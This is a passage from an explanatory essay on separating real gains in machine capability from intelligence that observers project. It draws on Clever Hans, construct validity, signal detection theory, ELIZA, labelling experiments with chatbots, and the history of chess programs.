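# Telling real gains in machine capability from intelligence that observers project

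## Judging ability from behaviour: the counting horse and the basic concepts

People judge a machine's intelligence by what it does, such as the answers it gives, the games it wins and the text it produces. Their judgment depends on both the machine and the observer, and either may change over time. A new system may be able to do more than its predecessor, but observers may also be reading ability into it or asking for less evidence than they used to. They can also deny an ability that a system has, because they raised the standard or ran a bad test. Psychologists faced these problems with animals well before computers existed. Their best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic.

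### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who spent four years teaching him with a counting frame, number cards and rewards of bread and carrots. By the summer of 1904, von Osten was showing him for free in a courtyard in the north of the city. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), lists the horse's feats. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot, moving his head or walking to the right object. When asked for two fifths plus one half, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, worked out calendar dates, spelled words using a table that turned each letter into a pair of numbers, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

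Fraud, the obvious suspicion, fitted the facts badly because von Osten took no money and Hans also answered other people while his master was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to determine whether anyone was deliberately helping the horse. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, while the circus manager, who knew the tricks of the trade, watched the whole man. None of them saw a signal. The commission reported that there were no tricks and that it believed unintentional signs of the familiar kinds were absent too. It asked for a serious investigation.

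Many readers took this as proof that the horse could think. Stumpf protested that the commission had taken no position on that, and its findings did not imply it. Ruling out fraud shows only that the questioner did not intend to signal, and an honest questioner can still give away the answer. The experts' failure to see any signals shows only that a circus manager could not detect them. Stumpf admitted that he had expected something more like an involuntary whisper than movements, because he could not believe a horse would catch what the circus manager missed. The commission's own records contained a hint that Hans was not calculating. In five trials, another man gave Hans a number while von Osten was away, and von Osten then came back and asked for a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result.

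Pfungst, a colleague of Stumpf's, ran the tests that settled the matter in October and November 1904, mostly in a tent in the courtyard. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. For the number cards, he showed Hans a card that nobody else present could see, and compared the results with trials in which the questioner had seen the card. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial together, so a tired or sulky horse should have done badly at both.

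| Test | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody present knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | all | none |

In the written-word test, the questioner could see the words but did not know the position of the one he asked for. Pfungst attributed the few successes in the right-hand column to chance.

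Von Osten explained the failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and started playing pranks. This would make the failures consistent with intelligence. But it cannot account for the results of Pfungst's other experiment, in which the questioner always knew the answer. Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in view or out of it. Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, but only two (6%) in the 35 in which he did not. In another 11 trials, it was unclear whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 18% right.

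An earlier test used smaller blinders, and Hans kept straining to see the questioner. In 39 of 108 trials, the experimenters could not tell whether he had succeeded. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it appear that Hans could answer correctly a little over half the time without seeing the questioner. One Berlin newspaper reported that the horse still gave correct answers in blinders.

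By this time Pfungst had found the signal by watching von Osten. After setting a problem, a questioner bends forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans starts to tap. When the expected count arrives, the questioner unknowingly jerks his head up slightly, and Hans stops. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. Lowering his head a little started the tapping in 29 of 30 trials, whether or not he had asked a question. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. This is stronger evidence than the blinder tests, which show only that Hans needed to see something, because the deliberate movements reproduced the performance without any arithmetic.

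The experiments also explained why Hans tapped faster when the number was large. Von Osten bent lower for large numbers, and the lower the questioner bent, the faster Hans tapped. Spectators had taken the faster tapping as a sign of intelligence, as if Hans wanted to get a dull job over with.

Hans even seemed to improve. In the first half of Pfungst's own trials as questioner, the horse got the number 7 right 53% of the time, and in the second half 96%. For the number 1, the figures were 49% and 92%. Pfungst attributed the gain not to the horse but to his own improvement as a questioner, since he had been unskilled at the start. Von Osten, who had years of practice, got about 90% throughout.

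### What a test score stands for

Von Osten's belief that Hans could add was an attribution, an observer's judgment that a system has some ability or mental quality. A capability is what the system can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions, regardless of who is watching. Hans had the impressive capability of responding accurately to tiny head movements from as far as three and a half metres away. Beyond four and a half metres, he got nothing right. The trials with blinders and with questioners who did not know the answer are control conditions, comparisons that remove or hold fixed one possible explanation of a result.

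The usual evidence of ability in AI systems is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. In a simple example from OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a researcher wants to know whether a model can do mathematics. That ability is the construct, which nobody can observe directly, so the researcher writes 1,000 multiplication problems with three-digit numbers and calculates the share that the model gets right. The score measures performance on those problems, and concluding from it that the model can do mathematics takes an argument. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, similarly separates what a model can do from the form of data, such as text or images, in which testers probe it.

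Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is named after. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test alone. A questionnaire that works for people does not automatically work for a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), even if the model fills it in plausibly. Lin draws on an account of validity that requires the attribute to be present in whatever is being tested, and changes in the attribute to cause changes in the score. Hans's score depended on the questioner's head movements, so even a high score was not a valid measure of arithmetic.

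Studies of language models have run into similar problems. Researchers gave GPT models moral dilemmas and reported humanlike preferences, such as saving more lives. Lin describes 2025 work in which Oh and Demberg changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Many of the preferences reversed, which makes it doubtful that the test measured moral judgment.

A score can also be too low. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular test. A student who panics may fail an exam despite having the competence, and one who cheats performs well without it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

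If a defender can always say that conditions were not ideal, no failure ever counts against the system. Millière and Rathkopf therefore set two requirements for blaming a failure on a task demand. The demand must actually make performance worse, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. Von Osten's talk of pranks would have had to meet the same requirements, and his only evidence for it was the failures it was meant to explain.

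### The two opposite errors

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something because it shows humanlike signs. Anthropocentric bias is denying that a system has an ability because it does not show or produce that ability in the human way. The primatologist Frans de Waal had already coined the word "anthropodenial" for this kind of denial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes under the same heading the habit of holding models to standards that humans would not meet either.

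Millière and Rathkopf suspect that AI researchers guard so hard against anthropomorphism that they neglect the opposite mistake, such as treating every failure as proof that a model lacks the ability. They discuss Hu and Frank (2024), who tested in two ways whether language models track grammatical agreement. One method showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which sentence was better. The other compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, which suggests that some models tracked agreement but answered incorrectly when asked about it.

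Unequal test conditions can also lead to wrong judgments of ability. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat language models at verb agreement in nested sentences. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

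Observers may deny credit even to a model that succeeds, because its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and they propose asking how general the method is instead. A model that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent at addition, even if no human adds that way, but a model that relies on a giant stored table of sums is not, because it can't answer a sum outside the table. By this standard, it isn't chauvinistic to deny that Hans could do arithmetic, because his method stopped working when the people around him did not know the answer, however unhuman it was.

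Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that a simple training objective does not show that a system cannot think. They are responding to the most common dismissal of language models, that a model is "just a next-token predictor" (a token is a word or piece of a word). People who make this argument infer from the simple objective that the system is simple, and from there that it does not think, usually without naming the capacity it supposedly lacks. But evolution also had a simple objective, and nobody concludes that humans cannot think because they are "just next-child producers".

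The three psychologists concede that the analogy is loose. Our ancestors' environment was probably richer than a body of online text, for example, and competition for resources may have mattered. They reply that people wrote the text for reasons, so a model that captures those reasons could predict it better, and training on prediction might therefore reward something closer to thought. This is plausible, but whether it happens is still an open empirical question. They also point out that most current models go through further training on human ratings and rule-based rewards, so "only trained to predict the next token" is often false.

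Hussain and colleagues treat the objection "it's just a machine" separately. If cognition is human by definition, the objection is consistent, but no evidence could bear on it. A milder version asks for very strong evidence, to guard against the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot, in which people read more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants. Hussain and colleagues accept this caution but want the same standards applied to humans and machines, since people also make elementary errors and nobody takes these as proof that people do not think. The AI effect is the opposite tendency, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

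The rebuttal refutes a bad argument for denying that a machine has an ability. As its authors acknowledge, this is not evidence that the machine has the ability. The rebuttal also doesn't apply to critics who name a specific deficit and test for it.

### Separating the standard from the evidence

Suppose that more people call this year's system intelligent than said so of last year's. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, offers a way to work out how much of the rise comes from a looser standard. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the basic set-up. An observer meets two kinds of case, signal and noise, and says yes or no to each. Every case makes an impression of some strength, and the observer says yes when the impression passes a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of signal cases that get a yes.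 The false-alarm rate F is the share of noise cases that get one. A hit rate means little alone, since someone who says yes to everything scores 100%. The two rates together give two separate quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of case make. When d′ is zero, the observer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means the observer leans towards yes. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict (c) but not how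 well they told the guilty from the innocent (d′).

A lenient criterion is not necessarily a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same two formulas to people checking AI-assisted work for unsupported statements. The best threshold depends on how common the errors are and how much harm comes from missing one or "correcting" something true. People who rely too heavily on the AI are using a criterion too lenient for the stakes, while those who are reflexively suspicious are using one that is too strict.

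Suppose that each year judges talk to the newest AI system and to a weak control, an old, unaltered program, without knowing which is which. Calling the newest system intelligent counts as a hit, and calling the control intelligent counts as a false alarm.

| Invented data | Newest system called intelligent | Control called intelligent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
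| A year later | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 |

For the first year, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842. The difference is 1.37, and the negative of half the sum is 0.16. The second row is calculated the same way.

The first column shows a gain of 15 points, but the judges also called an unchanged program intelligent twice as often as before, so their standard must have dropped. Measured from the control's average, the threshold fell from 0.84 standard deviations to 0.25. If the gap between the systems had stayed at 1.37, that drop alone would have raised approval to about 87%. The looser standard therefore accounts for slightly more than the whole rise, and the gap to the control did not grow. This is moving the goalposts, or changing the criterion for success after seeing the result. People usually complain about this when the criterion becomes stricter, but here it became looser.

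The control's approval rate is a better guide than c to whether the judges' standard has changed. If the control had stayed at 20% while approval of the other system rose to 85%, d′ would have climbed to 1.88, a real widening of the gap. But c would still have fallen to about −0.10, because the midpoint between the two systems would have moved even with the judges' standard unchanged.

The formulas assume that impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of case. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and researchers cannot test it with yes/no answers. The more serious problem is that d′ measures the gap judges perceive, so a system that writes longer and smoother answers might widen its gap from the control without being able to do anything new.

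Real judges show how much depends on the observer. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected answers from people and from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. Judges saw one human and one machine answer side by side in the analysis, though one after the other on the screen, and had to pick out the machine's. Human judges managed a d′ of 1.36 against GPT-4 and only 0.77 against GPT-5. When the job was to pick out the human answer instead, the figure fell from 1.10 to 0.27. (In this design c picks up only a preference for the answer in the first or second position, so it does not measure how readily judges credit a machine with intelligence.)

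GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones than GPT-4's, but a simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation still distinguished them from human answers with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5 itself, when used as the judge, reached a d′ of about 2 on both versions of the task. Most of the difference was still present in the text, and the human judges were missing it. A low d′ can mean either that two things are alike or that the observer is not good at telling them apart, and finding out which requires a second, better observer.

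### Mitchell's six principles

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI researchers should borrow methods from researchers who study animals and babies. She set out six principles in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and in the essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

1. Know your own anthropomorphic biases. A monkey that seems to be smiling happily in a photograph may be terrified.
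2. Doubt other people's hypotheses and your own, and design controls for other ways the behaviour could come about. Mitchell thinks this may be the most important principle and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Clever Hans is one of her examples, although in her retelling the 1904 inquiry found his abilities genuine, which is more than the commission signed. Another concerns babies, who in a 2007 study reached for a puppet that had helped a climber up a hill. A second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that the babies' choices followed the bouncing. The original team disputed this, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.
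3. Vary the test items, to see whether the ability survives changes that should not matter.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Consider competence as well as performance. Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, because they do not search for them. Many later researchers think the babies know, but forget or cannot coordinate the search.
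6. Analyse the failures and welcome negative results. If a model scores 88%, the 12% it got wrong may be the best guide to how it works.

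## ELIZA and experiments that change only what users are told

Pfungst had to work out from the outside how Hans produced his answers. With ELIZA, a conversation program from the 1960s, anyone can look up the rules behind each reply, so what the program could do is much more certain than what its users believed about it. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published its workings because he thought people were too impressed by it. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) predicted that an observer who understood the program would think "I could have written that" and move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

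### From a sentence to a reply

Users typed remarks on a typewriter linked to a shared IBM computer, and ELIZA's replies appeared on the same typewriter. ELIZA only transforms text. A separate file, the script, lists the words to look for and what to do with them. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who kept patients talking by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can hold a conversation while knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

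The script ranks some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If "I" had priority, the reply might be "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk about everybody usually have a particular person or event in mind, so the program can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program only compares the keywords' numerical ranks, and the psychology behind the reply comes from Weizenbaum.

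Each keyword has decomposition patterns, which split the sentence into parts, and each pattern has reassembly rules, which build a reply from the parts. Weizenbaum printed the whole DOCTOR script, so readers can trace a line from his sample conversation, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

1. The program reads from left to right. "Well" is not in its dictionary. It reaches the comma without having found a keyword, so it deletes everything up to and including the comma.
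2. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the program changes it to "your". It also changes "me" to "you", but this is a plain swap and doesn't make "me" a keyword. None of the other words are in the dictionary. The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. Because "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, the program prepares a remark for later. It picks one of four templates at random, in this case "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your …", fills the gap with the words after "your" and stores the result.
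4. It tries the first pattern for "my", which requires a family word such as "mother" somewhere after "your". "Boyfriend" is not on the family list, so the pattern fails.
5. The second pattern is any words, then "your", then any words. It matches, and the third part is "boyfriend made you come here".
6. The first reassembly rule for this pattern is "your" followed by the third part. The program prints "Your boyfriend made you come here" and notes that it has used this rule. The next match will get the next rule on the list, "Why do you say your …".

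The program prints the stored remark about the boyfriend twelve inputs later, after the user says that her father is afraid of everybody and then types the single word "Bullies." This word is not a keyword, so the program can print either a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or the oldest remark in its store. It would have printed the same remark in reply to any other word that was not a keyword, but it looks as if the therapist has been thinking about the boyfriend all along and has now connected him with bullying.

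An earlier part of the conversation is just as deceptive. As the user talks about her mother and father, ELIZA asks to hear more about her family, asks who else in the family takes care of her, repeats "Your father", and later asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. These replies come from the four reassembly rules of the family pattern, used in script order, though they seem like a therapist's deliberate line of questioning. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told readers that any continuity they had noticed in the dialogue was an illusion, except in the last reply.

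Weizenbaum also had a standard for understanding that did not depend on users' reactions. He wrote that the crucial test is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, and that keeping a conversation going is not enough. ELIZA discards everything it is told except the remarks it stores. If a man says that he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a better program should infer that he may be widowed or divorced, but ELIZA cannot. The evidence for how ELIZA works has held up well. The original code turned up in MIT's archives in 2021, and in December 2024 engineers ran it on an emulated IBM 7094, where it reproduced the published conversations almost exactly.

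### What users did, according to Weizenbaum

The best-known evidence about ELIZA's users is a story about Weizenbaum's secretary, which he first printed in 1967. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. In the 1966 paper he had already written that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many or how he had tried to convince them. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

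These are anecdotes from one man, and the details are hard to check. Berry and Ciston (2024), part of a team that studies ELIZA's history, searched the records for the secretary and for the "young lady" of the sample conversation, neither of whom Weizenbaum named. Later writers often treat them as one person. In Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, for example, the woman with the boyfriend is also the one who asks Joe to leave. Berry and Ciston think the young lady may have been a composite of several users. They found hand-edited transcripts, and a version from March 1965 doesn't mention a mother. They are more confident about the secretary. An informant who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s remembered meeting her, and by August 2024 the team believed it knew her name.

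Even if the stories are accurate, it is unclear what they show about belief. Weizenbaum told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. He wrote that the replies quickly got worse when users did step out of it. A user who confided in DOCTOR was therefore following his instructions. The secretary may simply have made her request because she was about to type something personal and her employer was watching. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them.

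Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam objected to the story on different grounds. In a 2019 podcast interview, she said it had always sounded arrogant to her, as if the point was how stupid the secretary must have been to think the exchange was meaningful. She saw a woman who needed "a landing pad for her feelings" and was willing to use the one in front of her. On this reading, the secretary might have used ELIZA knowing exactly what it was.

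In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum said that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, were "instant converts" who urged him to develop ELIZA for clinical use, while a group at Massachusetts General Hospital was more cautious. But the psychiatrists could have thought the program useful without thinking that it understood anything.

Weizenbaum may have been less surprised by all this than the stories suggest. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he did not intend to build a chatbot, and other historians see the program as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. In 1962, Weizenbaum had written that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some observers for some time. He suggested measuring success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by how long they took to catch on, which measures only the intelligence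 that observers attribute to the program.

### Belief, pretence and play

In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect narrowly, as reading too much understanding into a computer's words. His example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction. Someone who thinks the machine is grateful is showing the effect. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, used it more broadly for the tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are.

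Hofstadter's version is easier to test because it requires two separate findings. The observer must believe that the program understands, and the program must lack understanding. ELIZA's script is good evidence that the program lacks it. Users' behaviour is a poor guide to what they believe, since people can treat a program as if it understood without believing that it does.

Turkle observed that some ELIZA users tried to work out how the program was built, so that they could trick it and expose it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it or make it talk nonsense. Turkle thought they wanted to keep up the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them. But to avoid these questions, they had to know roughly what the program could not handle, so they were hardly deluded. Their avoidance also made the conversations a weak test of the program, because it left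 out the inputs on which ELIZA would have failed.

Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, argued in 2008 that ELIZA's initial illusion is fragile and that long exchanges typically turn into play. Users either try to make the program say ridiculous things or help it stay coherent. Those who help it are taking part in a kind of fiction, willingly suspending disbelief as they would when reading a novel. If he is right, transcripts of long and apparently intimate sessions can't show what users believed, because a person playing along and a person taken in might type the same words. Researchers need to ask people what they think, and to compare people who differ only in what they have heard about the program.

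### The same program with a different introduction

Weizenbaum proposed experiments of this kind in the 1966 paper. He wanted to know how far a researcher could degrade ELIZA's performance before people stopped finding it credible, what difference the initial instructions made, and what people would conclude if they knew they were talking to a machine. Later researchers have tested the effect of the instructions by randomly assigning people different descriptions of the same system. If the groups then rate the system differently, the difference must come from the observers.

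In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 160 people talk to a mental-health chatbot running on GPT-3, a large language model, and another 150 talk to one running on ELIZA. Before the conversation, the researchers told each person that the chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Afterwards, each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

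| Average rating (1–7) | GPT-3, "manipulative" | GPT-3, "no motives" | GPT-3, "caring" | ELIZA, "manipulative" | ELIZA, "no motives" | ELIZA, "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 3.81 | 4.59 | 5.13 | 2.02 | 1.88 | 1.83 |
| Empathetic | 3.88 | 4.15 | 5.24 | 1.62 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
| Gave effective mental-health advice | 3.58 | 3.65 | 4.52 | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Seemed human | 3.31 | 3.22 | 3.98 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
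| Often said things that made no sense | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.57 | 6.13 | 6.57 | 6.59 |

For GPT-3, the differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. The gap in trust between the "caring" and "manipulative" groups is 1.3 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a short statement. The "manipulative" description lowered trust but barely changed how people rated the advice, while the "caring" description raised both.

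For ELIZA, none of these differences is significant. People thought its replies were nonsense, and describing it as caring did not help. This is evidence against the idea that people will read understanding into anything that answers them. It doesn't refute Weizenbaum's stories, since his users had never used a computer that could converse and he had coached them to play the patient. But it suggests that the description matters most when the replies are good enough to support it. The gap between the two programs was also larger than any effect of the description. With no motives mentioned, GPT-3 scored 4.59 for trust and ELIZA 1.88.

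The study's abstract emphasises a different comparison, between people who perceived a caring motive and those who did not, where the gaps are much larger. Among GPT-3 users, those who concluded that the chatbot was caring gave it 5.42 for empathy, while those who concluded that it was manipulative gave it 2.94. Even ELIZA got 3.40 from the few who thought it was caring. But Pataranutaporn and colleagues randomly assigned the descriptions, not the conclusions people reached. Someone who had a good conversation might decide afterwards that the chatbot was caring, so these larger gaps do not show the effect of the belief itself.

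Calling the system constant is also a problem, because GPT-3 responds to what people type, and people who expect a caring chatbot may type different things. The researchers made this point to MIT News. Pataranutaporn described a feedback loop to Scientific American, in which users who think the AI is caring become more positive towards it, and its replies then become more positive too. The transcripts give some support to this. Among GPT-3 users who concluded that the chatbot was manipulative, the tone of both sides became more negative during the conversation, while the corresponding ELIZA group showed no such trend. So some of the people who gave GPT-3 higher ratings may have been accurately reporting a better conversation. The description still caused the difference, but partly by changing the replies as well as users' judgment of them.

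### The same words with a different label

Researchers can remove the feedback loop by preparing all the replies in advance. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), did this with 492 students in Germany. Each student answered a series of questions online and, after each one, read an answer to the same question from a partner who seemed to be typing live. Six people had written one set of answers in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the other in February 2024, in the role of six invented students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from less to more overlap.

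In the first study, all participants believed their partner was human. When the questions were personal, such as one about a most treasured memory, the AI's answers produced more closeness than the human ones (4.48 against 3.85). With small talk, the human answers did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The AI probably did better on the personal questions because its answers contained more self-disclosure, which Kleinert and colleagues measured by counting words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI was answering as an invented student, so it had none of a real person's reasons to hold back with a stranger. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more.

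The second study used only the personal questions and added two groups who believed their partner was an AI, though one of these groups was reading the human answers. This gives four combinations of writer and label. The two averages in the right-hand column can be calculated from the overall averages the study reports.

| Average closeness | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.85 | about 3.69 |
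| Written by PaLM 2 | 4.48 | about 3.75 |

Across both kinds of writer, closeness averaged 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label. Since participants read the same words under both labels, the label must have caused the difference. The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (a partial eta squared of 0.015, meaning the label explains about 1.5% of the variation not explained by the other factors). People who thought they were dealing with an AI may have put less into the exchange. They wrote shorter answers, 182 words on average against 198, and people who wrote less felt less close.

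The study's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the test of whether the AI's lead depends on the label was not significant (p = 0.155). The lead is significant under one label and close to zero under the other, in the table's right-hand column, but this difference might reflect chance variation between groups of about 80 people. There is good evidence that the label lowers closeness overall, but weaker evidence that it removes an advantage specific to AI.

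### Messages about AI in general

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked about mental abilities, which bear more directly on intelligence than trust or closeness do. In November 2024, they divided 470 American adults without a background in computing into four groups. Three groups each watched one of three videos, all under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The fourth group saw no video. The videos shared a narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how the models learn from data. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

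The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings for cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and for emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, but hardly anyone in any group thought a language model gets tired or has other bodily feelings. The effect remained after the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, so people were not just repeating what they heard. The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings below those of people who saw no video.

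In August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video changed what people believed about language models. This time they also measured how often people followed a model's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two options, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. Participants chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time, and the video made no significant difference, with all four groups between 74% and 77%.

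The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video showed the steepest drop in reliance on responses that contradicted themselves, from 87% to 57%. All groups relied less on such responses, and the average for all participants fell from 85% to 62%. The machine video seems to have made people a little more alert to bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues also found that using Theta weakened the effect of the companion video on ratings of cognitive capacities, which fell from 5.83 to 5.41 among people who answered the questions first. This comparison was exploratory, but the result is what one would expect if experience with a system competes with what people have heard about it.

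### What a labelling effect leaves open

A labelling effect in these experiments shows only that the description influenced people's judgment, which can happen whether the system is good or bad. It doesn't show that people who credit a language model with abilities are responding to the description rather than to what the model can do. Similarly, if teachers give an essay a lower mark when they think a weak student wrote it, we learn that their expectations affect their marking, but we still don't know how good the essay is.

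The effect also doesn't show which group is mistaken. Kleinert and colleagues describe the lower closeness under the AI label as an anti-AI bias, but the human label could equally have inflated closeness, and the study had no unlabelled group to compare with. It is not even obvious what a correct rating would be, since feeling close to someone who does not exist might be an error however well the text was written. The advantage of PaLM 2's answers in the first study did come from the text, because everyone there had the same label. Both the text and what participants were told about its source affected the ratings, and only varying them separately could show this.

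Testing a system without relying on its users' impressions can at least show who is right about its abilities. People rated GPT-3's mental-health advice 3.58 or 4.52 depending on what they had heard about its motives, but neither rating measures whether the advice was good. Someone would have to check the advice or see whether the people who followed it got better. In Chen and colleagues' second study, Theta was known in advance to be right half the time, whichever video people had watched.

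## From chess to general intelligence: when the criteria change

A label can change people's judgment of a system within minutes. Over longer periods, people also change their minds about which achievements would show intelligence. Chess is the best-documented case, because decades before a winning program existed, researchers wrote down what it would prove.

### Why chess seemed to require thought

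In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) considered chess an ideal problem for a machine because its rules and goal are exact, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. People generally believed that playing chess well required thinking, so if a machine solved it, Shannon wrote, we would have to either admit that mechanized thinking was possible or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". He did not say which response would be right.

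Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, was bolder, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A year later he wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*).

The size of the game made this plausible. A player has up to 38 legal moves per turn, and a typical game lasts about 42 moves on each side, according to the Computer History Museum. That allows $38^{84}$ sequences of moves, a number with 133 digits. No computer could try them all, so a winning program would apparently need something like a human player's sense of which moves to consider.

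Chess programmers found a way to examine far fewer positions. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program reject a move as soon as it finds one strong reply. This can cut the effective number of options per turn from 38 to about six, so looking four turns ahead takes about 1,300 positions instead of two million. Some programmers also added rules of thumb from human play, but programs that used them occasionally rejected a brilliant move because it looked bad, and they were overtaken by programs with less chess knowledge and faster hardware. Deep Blue, the machine IBM built to play the world champion, Garry Kasparov, evaluated about 200 million positions a second, using software techniques that were mostly 20 years old.

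### Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrote that there might someday be chess programs that could beat anyone, but that they would also have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the reply Hofstadter imagined such a program giving to an invitation to play: "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and look at it from above, and that a program with this ability would not be limited to chess.

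The claim is that if a program can beat anyone at chess, it is generally intelligent. A program that could beat everyone at chess but do nothing else would refute it.

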